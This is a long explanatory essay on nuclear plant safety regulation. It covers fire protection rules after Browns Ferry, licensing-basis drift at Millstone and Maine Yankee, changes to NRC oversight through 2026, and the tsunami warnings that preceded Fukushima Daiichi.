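The NRC set up a review group four days after the fire. The group's report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), called for a "balanced approach" that took account of each plant's design. The group did not think every plant needed every improvement. NRC staff turned the recommendations into guidance in May 1976 and issued a version for older plants in February 1977.

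Under the guidance, each licensee was to work out how much combustible material a room contained and how long it could burn. For instance, if the cables and other material in a room could burn for two and a half hours, its walls had to withstand a three-hour fire, and the plant could add at most enough material to burn for another half hour. The guidance also recommended fire breaks along cable routes, which many companies provided by coating their cables with fire retardant.

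Sandia National Laboratories then tested these measures for the NRC. In one test, engineers lit a cable tray near the bottom of two stacks of seven, with further trays 5 feet above and 3 feet to the side representing the redundant train. Existing guidance accepted those distances, and the cables had passed the standard flame test. The test showed that a fully developed fire below could plausibly cross the 5-foot gap. Sandia also tested cable coatings, which varied widely in effectiveness. Bare cable caught fire in about five minutes, and the weakest coating delayed ignition only slightly. Cable with either of the two best coatings did not ignite in any of the full-scale tests.

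The NRC proposed a binding rule in May 1980 and allowed 30 days for comment. The commissioners debated it at three meetings that October and published it on 19 November. Its technical core is Appendix R to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, written for plants operating before 1979. Where cables or equipment for two redundant shutdown trains share a fire area, the licensee has three main ways to make sure that one survives:

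1. Separate them with a fire barrier rated for three hours.
2. Keep them more than 20 feet (6 metres) apart horizontally, with nothing combustible in between, and install fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers.
3. Enclose one train in a barrier rated for one hour, and install detectors and automatic suppression.

Suppose a room contains two cable trays 12 feet apart. One serves pump A and the other pump B, and either pump can cool the core. A third tray, with cables for ordinary lighting, crosses the space between them, so one fire could spread along it and disable both pumps.

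Under the first option, the licensee builds a wall between the two trays or wraps one of them in material that withstands fire for three hours. This option doesn't depend on sprinklers, so the barrier alone must stop the fire. Under the second, the licensee moves one tray by more than 8 feet and reroutes the lighting cables, because their plastic insulation could carry the fire across. In a finished plant this means tearing out cables and laying new ones, and Taylor and McGrattan describe the cost as prohibitive. Under the third, the licensee leaves all the trays in place, wraps the cables for pump A, and adds detectors and sprinklers, which must control the fire within an hour, before it gets through the wrap.

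The third option is likely to be the easiest in an existing plant, but its protection depends on the quality of the wrap. The rule also requires the same protection whether the room holds enough fuel to burn for twenty minutes or two hours, whereas the 1976 guidance started from how long the fuel could burn.

### Why compliance took decades

The first dispute was about the coatings. Companies had bought them in the late 1970s to satisfy the NRC, which had approved them. The proposal for the new rule said that coatings slow a fire but do not stop the plastic underneath from burning, and in 1983 the NRC clarified that even coated cables counted as combustible material. In the example, coating the lighting cables would not make the second option acceptable.

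The Connecticut Light and Power Company challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on the industry's behalf. It argued that the NRC had not disclosed the technical basis, that the final rule differed too much from the proposal, that 30 days was too short for comments, and that the NRC had broken its own procedure for imposing new requirements on existing plants. In 1982 the court called the NRC's disclosure "less than exemplary" and found that the technical material did not prove that a system using coatings must be worse than the three options. But it reluctantly upheld the rule because a licensee could apply for an exemption by showing that its own arrangement was safe enough. The Supreme Court did not take the case.

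This made exemptions central to how the rule worked. Companies had only 30 days from the rule's effective date to apply, and even companies with fire plans already approved by the NRC had to apply if those plans did not match the new rule. Much also depended on interpretation. "No intervening combustibles", for example, turned out to mean no significant quantity of them, and the NRC said in 1986 that what counted as significant was a matter of judgement. The commissioners were still discussing how to interpret Appendix R in October 1985, according to the list of meetings in *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* (Stroup, Kratchman and colleagues, 2009).

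Wraps made of Thermo-Lag and three other barrier materials later failed to perform as designed when the NRC tested them in full-scale fires. Lochbaum writes that tests in the late 1980s and early 1990s found many wraps failing before their rated time, including a one-hour wrap that lasted less than ten minutes. With that wrap, the sprinklers in the example would have had less than ten minutes to save pump A's cables instead of an hour. Problems continued into the 2000s with Hemyc, whose outer covering could shrink in a fire and open the joints. The NRC contacted 11 plants that used it and in 2006 asked for permanent corrections.

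Instead of replacing bad wraps, many owners planned to send workers to operate pumps and valves by hand if a fire destroyed both sets of cables. The NRC allowed such manual actions in place of the required protection only if it had reviewed and approved them. According to Lochbaum, one plant reportedly relied on nearly 300 without that approval. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a paper by the campaign group NIRS, accuses TVA of omitting the required review at Browns Ferry.

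The 1975 fire is a strong argument against relying on manual actions. Workers went into the reactor building three times to open cooling valves by hand but never reached them, because the smoke was dense and their air tanks lasted only 18 minutes. A manual action can still be reasonable if the valve is in another part of the plant and the crew has an hour to get there. The approval mattered because somebody had to check the route, the time and the smoke.

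In 2004 the NRC adopted most of NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard, as a voluntary alternative to Appendix R. A plant that chooses it can use fire models and probabilistic risk assessment to decide where protection matters most. A room with little fuel and few important cables may need less protection than Appendix R requires, and a more dangerous room may need more. The plant can also use manual actions that meet set criteria without requesting approval for each one. As an incentive, the NRC offered to hold back on enforcement while plants made the change.

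Even this was slow. Two plants tried it first, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that it proved much more complex and expensive than anyone had recognised. The NRC did not approve the first programme, at Shearon Harris in North Carolina, until June 2010. It approved the Browns Ferry programme on 28 October 2015 and gave each reactor there until the end of its second refuelling after that date to comply fully.

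### Too rigid or too little enforced

The complaint that the rule was over-prescriptive has considerable merit. The NRC replaced a method based on each room's fuel with three fixed options, gave the industry a month to respond, and stopped recognising coatings it had recently accepted, two of which had done very well in its own tests. The NRC did have reason for caution, because the coatings varied so much. Taylor and McGrattan add that the old tests probably checked the cables at only 28 volts, which makes the electrical results unreliable and tends to understate the damage.

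The evidence on cost is weaker. Nuclear Engineering International quotes "one observer" in 1976 who put the retrofits at $7 billion to $12 billion, and says nobody knows the actual figure. The observer was almost certainly Comey, whose own range was $7.68 billion to $12.343 billion. His figure is no guide to what Appendix R cost, because he was estimating the cost of rewiring every plant to get complete separation, four years before the NRC issued the rule, which let owners wrap cables instead. For comparison, the fire cost TVA about $10 million in direct losses and $300 million to $500 million indirectly, mostly because both reactors were shut for 18 months.

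The opposite complaint is that the rule hardly mattered because the NRC didn't enforce it. ISHN's *Scientists demand enforcement of nuclear power fire safety regulations* counts 46 reactors in violation, almost half the country's total, and says the NRC preferred granting extensions to issuing violation notices. By December 2015, according to Lochbaum, about a third of reactors met neither the 1980 rule nor the 2004 alternative. Both figures come from critics, but they are consistent with the NRC's own policy of holding back on enforcement.

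In its defence, the NRC could cite its *Fire Protection Program for Operating Reactors* (2014), which states that only the 1975 fire has ever affected the safe operation of an American reactor. A non-compliant plant with a faulty wrap could also still have detectors, sprinklers and a trained fire crew, so Lochbaum's joke that Browns Ferry was protected "unless a fire occurs" goes too far.

But a clean record proves as little about fire safety as it did about scrams before the Salem failures, and other serious fires did occur. One at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska disabled more than half the power supplies for emergency equipment. According to Power Magazine's *Fire Safety Again Tops Nuclear Agenda*, the NRC calculated that fire accounted for half of all reactor safety risk. By that estimate, the agency had left the largest single safety problem unresolved for a generation.

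The complaint about enforcement seems more serious than the one about the rule's rigidity. A company with a good case against one of the three options could ask for an exemption, though the process was slow, while people living near a plant that used unapproved manual actions had no comparable remedy. The two problems also made each other worse. Many existing plants could not meet the rule at reasonable cost, which gave the NRC a reason to negotiate with them one at a time, and this gave owners less reason to hurry.

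### The rules today

American plants now follow either NFPA 805 or the older fixed fire protection requirements. The NRC has approved 27 programmes under NFPA 805 and expects no more applications. Inspectors check fire protection every quarter, with more intensive inspections every year and every three years. For new reactors, the NRC assumes that a fire in any one area will disable everything there, so designers have to put redundant trains in different areas. This avoids most of the arguments about fire wraps and separation distances, but it came too late for plants whose cables were already installed.

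The NRC is still testing how the coatings age. In 2011 inspectors at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina noticed that cable coatings had changed colour, and nobody had good data on how the material aged. The NRC expects to finish the tests by the end of fiscal year 2027 and will not issue conclusions or new guidance on coatings before then.

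## Checking that a plant matches its licence: Millstone and Maine Yankee

Many plants fell short of the fire rule for decades, partly because wraps that looked sound on paper did not work. In the mid-1990s the NRC also found that it could not tell whether whole plants still matched the designs it had licensed. Two of them, Millstone in Connecticut and Maine Yankee in Maine, clearly did not.

### What a licence rests on

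A plant's licensing basis is the set of design details, analyses and commitments on which its permission to operate rests. Most of it is in the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and includes calculations of how it would respond to a range of accidents. The rest is in the technical specifications, the NRC's regulations and the licensee's written commitments to the agency. GAO pointed out in 1997 that the NRC had no precise definition of a safe plant. The agency presumed that a plant was safe if it ran within its approved design and followed the regulations, but this presumption is of little use unless someone knows whether the plant meets those conditions.

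A plant can drift from its licensing basis without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an emergency diesel generator can supply 3,000 kilowatts and the original analysis puts the emergency load at 2,800. Over fifteen years, twelve engineers each add a fan or pump that draws 20 kilowatts. Each compares the addition with the original 2,800, sees enough spare capacity and approves it. The load is now 3,040 kilowatts, and the generator may fail when the plant loses offsite power. If someone had updated the analysis after every change, the eleventh engineer would have seen that the new load exceeded the generator's capacity.

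### The test for changes in 10 CFR 50.59

Plants make far too many changes for the NRC to approve each one. Section 50.59 of its regulations lets a licensee alter the plant or its procedures without asking, as long as the technical specifications stay the same and the change passes a test. According to eCFR, the licensee needs the NRC's approval if the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed;
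- more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding;
- depart from a method of calculation described in the safety analysis report.

The licensee has to keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

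For example, suppose the safety analysis for a 2,000-megawatt reactor assumes that staff wait 250 hours after shutdown before moving the whole core into the spent-fuel pool, where water cools it. The managers want to start after 150 hours, which would save about four days. By the decay-heat formula given earlier, a core that has run for a year gives off 4.4 megawatts at 250 hours and 5.3 at 150, about a fifth more. An engineer must therefore calculate whether the pool stays below its temperature limit. If it does so with only the equipment and procedures that the report already describes, and none of the other criteria applies, the plant can make the change and file the evaluation. If the pool stays cool only because the crew connects another cooling system to it in a new way, that connection could fail too, and the plant probably needs approval.

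The older test was stricter on paper. As the Federal Register (1998) records, a change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which taken literally covers any increase at all. The final rule in the Federal Register (1999) introduced the word "minimal". For the consequences of an accident, the NRC's staff treated a rise as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. After ten such changes, the share of the gap remaining could be as low as

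0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so ten minimal changes could use up about 65% of the margin. A second cap, from the guidance for NRC reviewers, would stop some plants sooner. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in a 1999 letter released by the NRC, objected that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure or explained how to manage the accumulation of small changes.

In June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to these criteria for some changes, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. The method relies on probabilistic risk assessment, so it needs a risk model that matches the plant.

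### Early unloading at Millstone

Millstone had three reactors, run by a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities. The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that staff would normally move a third of the core to the spent fuel pool, no sooner than 150 hours after shutdown. It treated moving the whole core as abnormal and assumed a wait of 250 hours. According to NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), staff started moving the whole core before 250 hours in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those. Nobody evaluated this under section 50.59. The pool's own heat exchangers could not handle the heat in most of these outages, so crews connected the reactor's shutdown cooling system to the pool. From 1980 to 1991 they did so without a written procedure.

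George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, challenged the practice. The question came up inside the company in June 1992. The company reported it to the NRC in October 1993, after a contractor had analysed it, but described a hypothetical early start and left out the seven real ones. In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly broken its licence for about 20 years and had obtained licence amendments through false statements (NRC, 1996).

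The NRC could have noticed much earlier, because the company had told NRC staff in 1988 that it routinely unloaded the whole core. The NRC's Inspector General found that regional staff knew about this, as the agency's chairman, Shirley Jackson, acknowledged in a letter. The resident inspectors had not realised that the practice differed from the normal procedure in the safety analysis report, because they did not know that part of the report well.

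In November 1995 the NRC amended the licence to permit unloading the whole core under new safeguards (NRC (1995)). It eventually rejected Galatis's claim that unloading the whole core had violated the licence, and decided that the practice reduced some risks during an outage. The violations were starting to unload too early, missing analyses and procedures, and providing incomplete information. Galatis had been right, however, about the danger of unanalysed heat.

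Unit 1 had shut for refuelling in late 1995, and the company shut the other two units in early 1996 as inspectors found more mismatches between the plant and its design. The NRC also looked for the same problem at other plants. Nine sites, with fifteen reactors in total, had to change their practices or their licensing bases, although the NRC considered the safety margins adequate everywhere.

The NRC did not let Millstone certify its own recovery. It ordered an independent check of the corrections and, separately, outside oversight of how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns. At Unit 3, the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy carried out the first of these. The company chose the firm, and the NRC approved the choice and the audit plan. According to the NRC, the firm worked in three tiers:

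1. It reviewed the design and licensing bases of 15 of the 88 most important systems in detail, including their connections to 51 others.
2. It checked the critical design features of the 22 systems needed in the accidents that the plant was designed to withstand.
3. It examined 11 of the processes by which the company made changes.

The third tier matters most for drift, because a company that corrects its drawings but keeps a faulty change process will soon have the same problem.

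In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, partly for failing to keep the plant as designed. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, and the company retired Unit 1. In 1999 the NRC also issued its findings on early unloading. Most of the violations were too old for a fine, and it imposed none.

### The computer code at Maine Yankee

Maine Yankee got into trouble over computer simulations of its emergency cooling system. In December 1995 an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be an employee accused engineers of manipulating the simulations to hide weaknesses in the system (The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*). The engineers worked for Yankee Atomic, a Massachusetts firm that did analyses for the plant.

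The simulations covered small coolant leaks, the kind of accident that had destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. A higher power level leaves more decay heat in the fuel, so a company that wants to raise the power must show that the emergency pumps can still keep the cladding below 2,200°F (1,204°C). The NRC had licensed Maine Yankee at 2,440 megawatts of heat in 1972 and approved increases to 2,630 and then 2,700. According to the Federal Register (1996), the letter alleged that managers at Yankee Atomic knew the cooling system failed to meet this limit at both higher levels in simulations run with a code called RELAP5YA, and that they misled the NRC to get the last increase.

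On 3 January 1996 the NRC limited the plant to 2,440 megawatts, about 90% of its approved power, to allow for uncertainty in the small-leak model. Its staff later confirmed that the plant's use of the code had not fully met the cooling rules or the NRC's conditions for using it. The agency also told the firms responsible that their models could not calculate the cooling system's performance for every size of leak, and asked them to explain why it should let them continue such work. These findings mean that the company had not properly demonstrated adequate cooling at 2,700 megawatts, but they do not prove that the cooling would have failed.

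In May 1996 the Inspector General criticised the NRC's handling of Maine Yankee, and Jackson set up an independent assessment (NRC (1996)). The team spent part of that summer checking whether the plant matched its design. *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (NRC (1996)) attributed the weaknesses to pressure to contain costs and a failure to find problems. An earlier study of the plant's culture had found that workers feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns, according to the Maine News Index (1996). Yet in 1994 the NRC had given the plant two "superior" ratings and two "good" ones, the Portland Press Herald (1994) reported.

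Maine Yankee shut down in December 1996, and its owners voted the following August to close it permanently, though the NRC had not ordered them to. The safety findings determined what they had to repair, and whether the repairs were worth making depended on the price of electricity. The NRC put the cost of an idle plant at $249,000 to $310,000 a day, or about $90 million to $115 million a year. A private study that GAO cited found 37 American nuclear sites at risk of closing because their electricity would cost more than the expected market price. By comparison, the same management ran all three Millstone units with the same lax attitude to the rules, but the company retired only the oldest.

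### How much the drift mattered

The early unloading at Millstone probably added very little risk. In the 2,000-megawatt example, suppose the pool holds 1,000 tonnes of water, already at the limit of 150°F (66°C), and all cooling stops. The water would start to boil after about nine hours if the core had cooled for 250 hours before staff moved it, or after about seven and a half if it had cooled for 150. Older fuel in the pool would shorten both times, but the crew would still have hours to restore cooling. The NRC agreed that the early starts at Millstone had caused no actual harm and that the pool had never exceeded its temperature limit.

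This supports the industry's case that the NRC was shutting safe plants over paperwork. By the NRC's daily figures, keeping three reactors shut for two years cost between $545 million and $680 million, excluding repairs. The fine equalled the cost of shutting one reactor for about a week. Under the old wording of section 50.59, trivial changes could also count as violations. The NRC in effect conceded that some of its demands had been excessive when it rewrote the rule to allow minimal increases.

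The NRC answered that compliance is evidence that a company controls its plant. Jackson argued that nuclear safety depends on full compliance with the regulations. Nobody at Millstone had calculated the heat load before the early starts, so the company did not know whether they were safe. A company that overlooks one mismatch for 17 years may well overlook a dangerous one. In 1993, for instance, workers at Millstone made about 30 attempts over 74 days to fix a leak in a high-pressure steam line without shutting down the reactor, and eventually made it worse. An inspector told GAO that the senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown but regional managers had overruled him.

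The NRC had the better argument, but it did not help much in deciding how long each plant should stay shut. Most mismatches between a plant and its licence are harmless, but an owner has to look for them to find the ones that matter. At Davis-Besse, the design faults in the high-pressure pumps and the emergency sump were found only after the corroded reactor head had shut the plant.

### The end of the watch list

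Jackson admitted that the NRC had stopped inspecting plants' designs too early. In October 1996 the agency, which could no longer vouch for the plants itself, demanded information from the licensees of all 110 reactors to show that they were running and maintaining them as designed.

Since 1986, the NRC's senior managers had met twice a year to put poorly performing plants on a watch list, which brought extra inspections and unwelcome publicity. GAO found in 1997 that plants were added too late for the list to serve as an early warning. Salem, where the trip breakers had stuck in 1983, was added only after its owner had shut the plant over other safety problems. Of the 43 faults that the NRC wanted corrected before Salem restarted, 38 had existed while the reactors were running. Cooper, in Nebraska, was never listed despite a long shutdown over safety problems. Consultants hired by the NRC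 found ten more plants whose indicators resembled those of listed plants.

GAO blamed a culture of tolerating problems, in which managers promised improvements and the NRC waited a year or two to see whether they worked. The NRC replied that defence in depth had kept even these plants adequately safe. GAO answered that defence in depth depends on the plant matching its design, which the NRC could not confirm. GAO recommended deadlines for repairs, penalties for missing them, and routine assessment of managers' competence. The NRC accepted the "basic thrust", but in January 1999 GAO still called its oversight "inadequate and slow".

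On 1 April 2000 the NRC replaced the watch list and its periodic ratings with the Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors carry out the same baseline inspections at every plant, and companies report numerical indicators such as unplanned scrams. The NRC grades inspection findings and indicators by colour and uses the results to place each reactor in one of five categories. The second to fourth bring increasing oversight, and the fifth requires a shutdown. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best category and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

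The new system is more objective and predictable than the old one, in which senior managers had no clear criteria. But it can only grade problems that someone finds, and Davis-Besse was still getting Green ratings while acid was eating through its reactor head.

### The revisions of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the biggest changes to the process since it began. Together with changes already under way, these cut direct inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). A site with two pressurised-water reactors had been getting about 2,012 hours a year, so it would now get roughly 1,250. Each site keeps at least two resident inspectors. Several of the changes affect how the NRC checks a plant's design and repairs:

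| Inspection | Staff proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plant modifications | Drop the separate procedure and move its main checks elsewhere | Approved |
| Engineering team | 175 hours every year | 175 hours every three years |
| Corrective action team | End the routine team inspection | Keep it every three years, with two people instead of four |
| Boric acid corrosion | Fewer hours | Approved |

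The staff based their case on a long improvement in performance. Precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and reactors scram about half as often, although scrams rose slightly in 2023 and 2024. The staff acknowledged that they could not use such trends to determine exactly how many inspection hours a plant needs. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would "right-size" the programme and let everyone concentrate on what matters most (Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026)).

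These trends are weak evidence about whether plants have drifted from their designs, because a mismatch enters the figures only when an event exposes it or somebody finds it. Fewer inspections could therefore make the figures look better. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said inspectors had found significant faults that plant staff had missed.

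In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell (2026) voted for the staff's package but raised several objections. He noted that inspection hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so the staff's comparison with 2000 made them look steadier than they had been. With a higher threshold for recording minor faults, some will now appear only in the company's own files, which makes the corrective action inspection more important. He considered a yearly engineering inspection essential and opposed making it less frequent before the NRC had reviewed the new arrangement.

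The commissioners made it less frequent anyway. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they also ordered a review of the engineering inspections 24 months after they begin, and allowed the staff to add inspections if safety performance declines significantly. If the inspections are spread evenly over three years, about a third of plants will not have had one by the review.

The dispute has since widened to the combined effect of all the NRC's reforms. The agency lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to figures Crowell gave senators in May (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). On 18 September, a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked Nieh to justify each change, including those to oversight, within 15 days.

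## Acting on a hazard that has not struck: warnings before Fukushima Daiichi

A plant can comply fully with its licence and still be dangerous if the licence assumes too small a flood. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi to about 14 metres above the local sea-level datum, while the ground under Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. These units lost nearly all their power, and three reactor cores melted. No tsunami had damaged the plant before, so there was no event to report or score. The warnings were forecasts, so TEPCO could always reply that they might be wrong.

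### The tsunami estimates from 1966 to 2011

TEPCO's figure for the highest tsunami at the site depended mostly on which earthquake it assumed.

| Year | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Highest level recorded at a nearby port, after the Chilean earthquake of 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A method published by Japan's civil engineers |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | A magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima, which a government body considered possible |
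| 2008 | About 9 m | A provisional model of the Jogan earthquake of 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The civil engineers' method with newer data |

When TEPCO built the plant, it cut a cliff more than 30 metres high down to 10 metres, partly to reach firmer ground and partly to reduce the cost of pumping seawater. The lowered site was still nearly 7 metres above the expected tsunami, although the seawater pumps stood lower, at 4 metres. Extra height would have been cheapest at this stage, because TEPCO could have dug away less of the cliff and paid more for pumping.

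In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. TEPCO says it used the method to set a design height of 5.4 to 6.1 metres and took the necessary measures. These were minor, since the water would still have stayed well below the main buildings. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from a commission appointed by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, criticised the power companies' involvement in developing the method and found that the regulator, NISA, had adopted it as a standard without checking it. The society has since acknowledged that its members failed to estimate the scale of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

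The strongest public warning came in July 2002, five months after the new method, when the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench from Sanriku, in the north, to Boso, near Tokyo. That included the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had been recorded. The Headquarters put the chance of one on any given stretch of the trench at about 6% over 30 years.

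*V. Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, describes how seismologists disagreed about the earthquakes possible off Fukushima. Many experts assumed that earthquakes repeat past patterns, and about four centuries of records suggested that the largest one there would be magnitude 7.5 and closer to shore than the trench. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading seismologist, replied that the record was too short to rule out a larger one near the trench. He was right about that, although he later withdrew his theory of how these earthquakes work. Hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there.

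The assessment's preface included wording, requested by the Cabinet Office, that warned of errors and limited data in general but did not single out the forecast for the trench. A government panel on disaster planning then debated which earthquakes to prepare for. Many members wanted to include places with no recorded large earthquake, but the panel's final report in 2006 left out the earthquake forecast off Fukushima. The panel's secretariat explained that including an earthquake would create a legal duty to plan for it, so the evidence had to be persuasive, and that the 2002 assessment gave a probability but no model of the fault.

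According to the parliamentary commission, TEPCO and NISA knew by 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that one higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. After that, they could reasonably disagree about how likely such a tsunami was, but not about whether it would be dangerous.

In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated how high the water could rise at the plant if the earthquake described in the 2002 assessment struck. It had no fault model for Fukushima, so it used one from an 1896 earthquake farther north, and got 15.7 metres. The calculation did not estimate how likely such an earthquake was. TEPCO staff thought a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars, and take about four years to build. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear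 division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the estimate first.

Research on the Jogan tsunami was a separate warning. Geologists had found sand from it far inland, and by about 2008 they had a rough model of the earthquake, though they were still uncertain of its extent and of the height of the waves along the Fukushima coast. A 9-metre tsunami would have swamped the seawater pumps without reaching the main buildings, so protecting the pumps would have been a useful and much cheaper response. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked the ministry preparing a new edition of the 2002 assessment to reconsider wording that made earthquakes like Jogan sound frequent. The ministry agreed to look at wording that might mislead, but the earthquake struck on 11 March, before it published the new edition.

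On 7 March, TEPCO told NISA that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres at the plant. The campaign group Greenpeace describes the briefing in *후쿠시마의 교훈* and accuses company officials of concealing the 2008 study. The tsunami struck four days later, which left enough time to shut down the reactors but not to build anything. Because of the delay since 2008, NISA and the public had also had no chance to question the company's decision. NISA is also partly to blame for the secrecy, because it neither published nor kept records of its instructions to reconsider the plant's tsunami defences.

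TEPCO also argued for waiting because it had estimated the chance of a tsunami above the design height at around 1 in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk to the core was not high. But *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that guidelines for older plants allow a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year from all causes. If most tsunamis above the design height would damage the core, this hazard alone would account for nearly all of that limit. The parliamentary commission called TEPCO's calculation biased. It also noted that TEPCO had cited the technical uncertainty of probabilistic methods as a reason for postponing action. That reason is hard to reconcile with TEPCO's use of a probabilistic estimate as reassurance.

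### Blackouts that regulators considered too unlikely

Events other than a tsunami could also cut a plant's power. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission advised in its design guide that plants need not prepare for a long station blackout, because staff could expect to restore the power lines or emergency generators. A working group of the commission reviewed this advice and left it unchanged in 1993. The parliamentary commission found that a regulator had told companies they could ignore the possibility, then asked them to write the justification. The English summary of its findings names the regulator as NISA, probably in error for the Nuclear Safety Commission, since NISA did not exist until 2001.

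The companies based their reasoning partly on the reliability of Japan's grid and diesel generators. This was fair for ordinary faults, but an earthquake can bring down several power lines together, and a flood can ruin every generator in a basement. TEPCO's procedures assumed that Fukushima Daiichi could cope without alternating current for eight hours, but this depended on batteries that a flood could also destroy.

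The plant had its own warning in October 1991, when a corroded pipe leaked seawater into the basement of Unit 1's turbine building and disabled an emergency diesel generator. The sea was calm and the other generators were unaffected, so the event would probably have received a modest score. But it showed that water in the basement could disable the equipment needed in a blackout.

On 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dyke at the Le Blayais nuclear plant in south-western France. The flood entered underground passages and disabled emergency cooling pumps at two reactors. The storm also disrupted power lines that these and the site's other reactors needed. Électricité de France had already accepted that the dyke should be higher but had postponed the work. After the flood, it raised the defences and reassessed its other plants.

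The Maanshan plant in Taiwan had a station blackout on 18 March 2001, which showed that such blackouts can happen in practice. Salt carried by sea fog caused faults on the transmission lines, and an electrical fault inside the plant ruined one of the two emergency power supplies. The diesel generator for the other failed to start. Unit 1 had no alternating current for about two hours, until the crew connected a spare generator. The reactor had already been shut down for most of a day, and a steam-driven pump served as a diverse backup, keeping the steam generators supplied with water.

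On 26 December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami reached the Madras plant in southern India. Water came through the seawater intake and flooded pumps, and the crew shut down the only reactor running. Off-site power and the diesel generators stayed available, so cooling continued. Afterwards, Japanese officials and companies studied flooding at their own plants, and this work led the regulator and TEPCO to share knowledge of the danger in 2006.

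Each of these events weakened an assumption behind the Japanese policy, and a regulator could have considered them together. None matched what happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where the grid, the generators and much of the battery power all failed. Japan's plans for severe accidents covered only faults that started inside the plant. In March 2007 a Japanese panel recorded that a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency also covered earthquakes and floods, but Japan's comments on the draft did not mention the difference. In January 2009 outside experts advised the Nuclear Safety Commission to include such hazards. The chairman said the commission would return to their suggestions later.

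### The American rules on blackout and portable equipment

The NRC's station blackout rule of 1988 required every plant to show that it could keep the core cool for a set time without alternating current. The time depended on how reliable the plant's generators were, how often the grid failed and how quickly power was likely to return. For most plants it was four or eight hours. Some owners added another generator, and others relied on steam-driven pumps and batteries.

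This rule alone might not have saved Fukushima Daiichi, which was already supposed to withstand a blackout for eight hours. The main difference was that American plants were legally required to analyse a blackout and prepare for it. But the rule was based on the assumption that power would be restored fairly soon and the batteries would stay dry.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. Section B.5.b of its order of 25 February 2002 led owners to provide portable pumps, power supplies for instruments, and instructions for cooling the core if much of the plant was lost. The NRC kept the section secret at first because it concerned security. It later briefed NISA, which did not pass the measures on to TEPCO.

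The parliamentary commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them. The evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion, because portable pumps need fuel, a clear road and a crew that has practised connecting them, and most can force water into a reactor only after someone has lowered its pressure. The American equipment was also meant for use after an attack and was not necessarily protected from floods. The NRC did not order every plant to protect portable equipment against natural hazards until March 2012. However, a crew that had trained with such equipment would have had better options than Fukushima's workers, whose emergency manual assumed that they could still read the reactor's instruments.

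### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, yet all three of its reactors shut down safely. The company had built the plant at 14.8 metres, although it had originally estimated a tsunami of only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, had no better fault model than TEPCO's engineers, but he gave more weight to what the model left out and argued for a high site because of historical tsunamis, including Jogan.

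Luck also helped Onagawa. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, leaving the site only 0.8 metres above the water. If the waves had been two metres higher, the plant would probably now be cited as an example of overconfidence. Only one of five off-site power lines survived, and water still entered Unit 2 through an opening for a tide gauge, disabling two of the unit's three diesel generators.

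At Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, the Japan Atomic Power Company raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The company acted without waiting for the science to settle, and it raised the wall only months before the 2011 tsunami, which reached about 5.4 metres at the plant. Workers had not finished sealing one section, so water disabled a pump and with it one of the three diesel generators. The other two kept the plant cool after the grid failed.

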